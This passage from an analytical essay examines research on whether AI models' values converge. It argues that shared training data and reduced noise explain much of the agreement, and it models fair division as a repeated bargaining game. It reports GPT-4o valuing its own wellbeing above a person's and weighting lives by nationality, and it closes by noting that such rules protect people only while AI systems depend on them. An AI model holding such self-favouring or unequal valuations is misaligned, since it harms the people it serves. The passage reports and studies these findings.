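Mazeika and colleagues compared the utilities of every pair of models and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. Models of similar ability also differed less as ability rose. The researchers suspect that the main cause is training on overlapping data. If so, the models aren't independent examples of minds reaching the same values.

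Models trained on similar text should also make similar mistakes, and other studies have found such shared mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that models from four families made similar errors about the features of 300 writing systems. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), models' ratings of classroom transcripts agreed with each other much more than with expert ratings. Similar training text explains these shared errors more plausibly than better reasoning does.

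Training text also seems to have a lasting effect on values. Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers during training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on different language models keep different leanings even when trained on the same human preferences. By the end of training, the top-scoring words included "Wonder" for a reward model built on Gemma and "LOVE" for one built on Llama.

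*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that leading models cluster at the most socially approved edge of human values instead of near the average person. It attributes this to the combined effect of training text and human feedback.

Shared data doesn't immediately explain why larger models are more alike, since small models are trained on much the same kind of text. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were also more consistent, so some of the convergence may just be a reduction in noise. Suppose each model's utilities consist of a shared part plus random error. If the two parts have equal variance, two models' utilities will have a correlation of 0.5. If the variance of the error then shrinks to a ninth, the correlation rises to 0.9, although the shared part hasn't changed.

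Proponents also argue by analogy that if large models come to represent facts in similar ways, they may do the same with values. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because larger models' ratings of meaning were closer to people's on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy, which seem particularly relevant to values. Successive models from OpenAI and Google have also moved in opposite directions on cooperation.

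Later studies have found even closer agreement between models. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each answer reflected one of ten values, such as benevolence, security or power. Correlations between the value profiles of any two models ranged from 0.99 to 1.00, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

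These figures exaggerate the contrast. Most of the models' profiles came from 75,000 answers each, while each person answered only about 107 scenarios, so chance made the people look more different from one another. The average human profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model profile, which suggests that some of the answers may simply have been better advice. Two of the tested models had written the answers. The models agreed less on a standard values questionnaire, where Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70.

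A model also may not have a single set of preferences to compare. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. The overall rankings barely changed (average correlation 0.96), but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5.

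Both results can be true because some comparisons are easy. Nearly any model will rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. This agreement produces a high overall correlation even if the rankings of more contentious outcomes change. Trhlik and colleagues compared each model with itself, but the same problem could affect comparisons between models.

Stated preferences may not motivate a model either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models, in return for high-quality work, outcomes they had said they preferred. The work was no better than when the models were offered outcomes they disliked, or nothing. Mazeika's group had found that the largest models named their highest-utility outcome in over 60% of open-ended questions, but a model can name an outcome without working to get it.

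Even if models are developing similar values, those values may not be fair. In Mazeika's tests, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These valuations might change with the context, but they are far from equal.

### When five cases count as one

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose we start 20% confident that very different minds tend to become fair. Each case we test has an 80% chance of looking fair if this is true and a 40% chance if it is false. We test five cases, which could be species or language models, and all five look fair.

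| | Chance of five positives if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Our confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases are independent | 32.8% | 1.0% | 89% |
| 50% chance that all five copied one source | 56.4% | 20.5% | 41% |
| 20% chance that the test makes everything look fair | 46.2% | 20.8% | 36% |

In the first row, the result is 32 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which changes the odds from 4 to 1 against to 8 to 1 in favour. In the second row, there is a 50% chance that one case determines all the others, so the result is only 2.7 times as likely if the claim is true.

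If the test may be flawed, 20 independent cases that all looked fair would raise our confidence to only 21%, barely above where we started. Even if the claim were true, we would expect about four of the 20 to look unfair, so perfect agreement would mostly be evidence that the test is flawed.

Language models trained on overlapping text are like the cases in the second row, and species tested with the same misleading control are like those in the third. When ten models agree almost perfectly, it is worth checking their training text and the questions they answered before concluding that they developed the same values independently.

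### Repeated dealings among near-equals

The best reply for convergence concerns behaviour more than values. Suppose two parties divide 1 unit in every round, and either could take the whole unit once, but the other party would then never deal with them again. Let δ be the weight each party gives to the next round relative to the present one. A share s in every round is worth s/(1 − δ) in total, compared with 1 from taking everything now, so a party receiving that share has no reason to take everything if δ is at least 1 − s.

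An even split is stable if both parties have a δ of at least 0.5. A 70:30 split is stable only if the party getting 30% has a δ of at least 0.7. Equal division therefore requires the least patience to maintain. If both have a δ of 0.8, every split from 20:80 to 80:20 is stable, and the parties face the problem Binmore describes of choosing among them. When nothing distinguishes the parties, half each is an obvious choice.

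This reasoning applies to both animals and machines, because it doesn't depend on what the parties are made of or whether they care about fairness. The experiments broadly support it. Far-sighted learners usually settled on even splits, and capuchins that pulled a bar together did better when they took turns getting the better food. In both cases, the party getting less could withhold something the other needed.

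It is therefore reasonable to expect AI agents of similar ability to develop stable rules for dividing resources, often fairly evenly, provided they deal with each other repeatedly, remember what happened and can walk away. By the same reasoning, such rules would protect people in their dealings with AI systems only as long as those systems needed something that people could refuse to provide.
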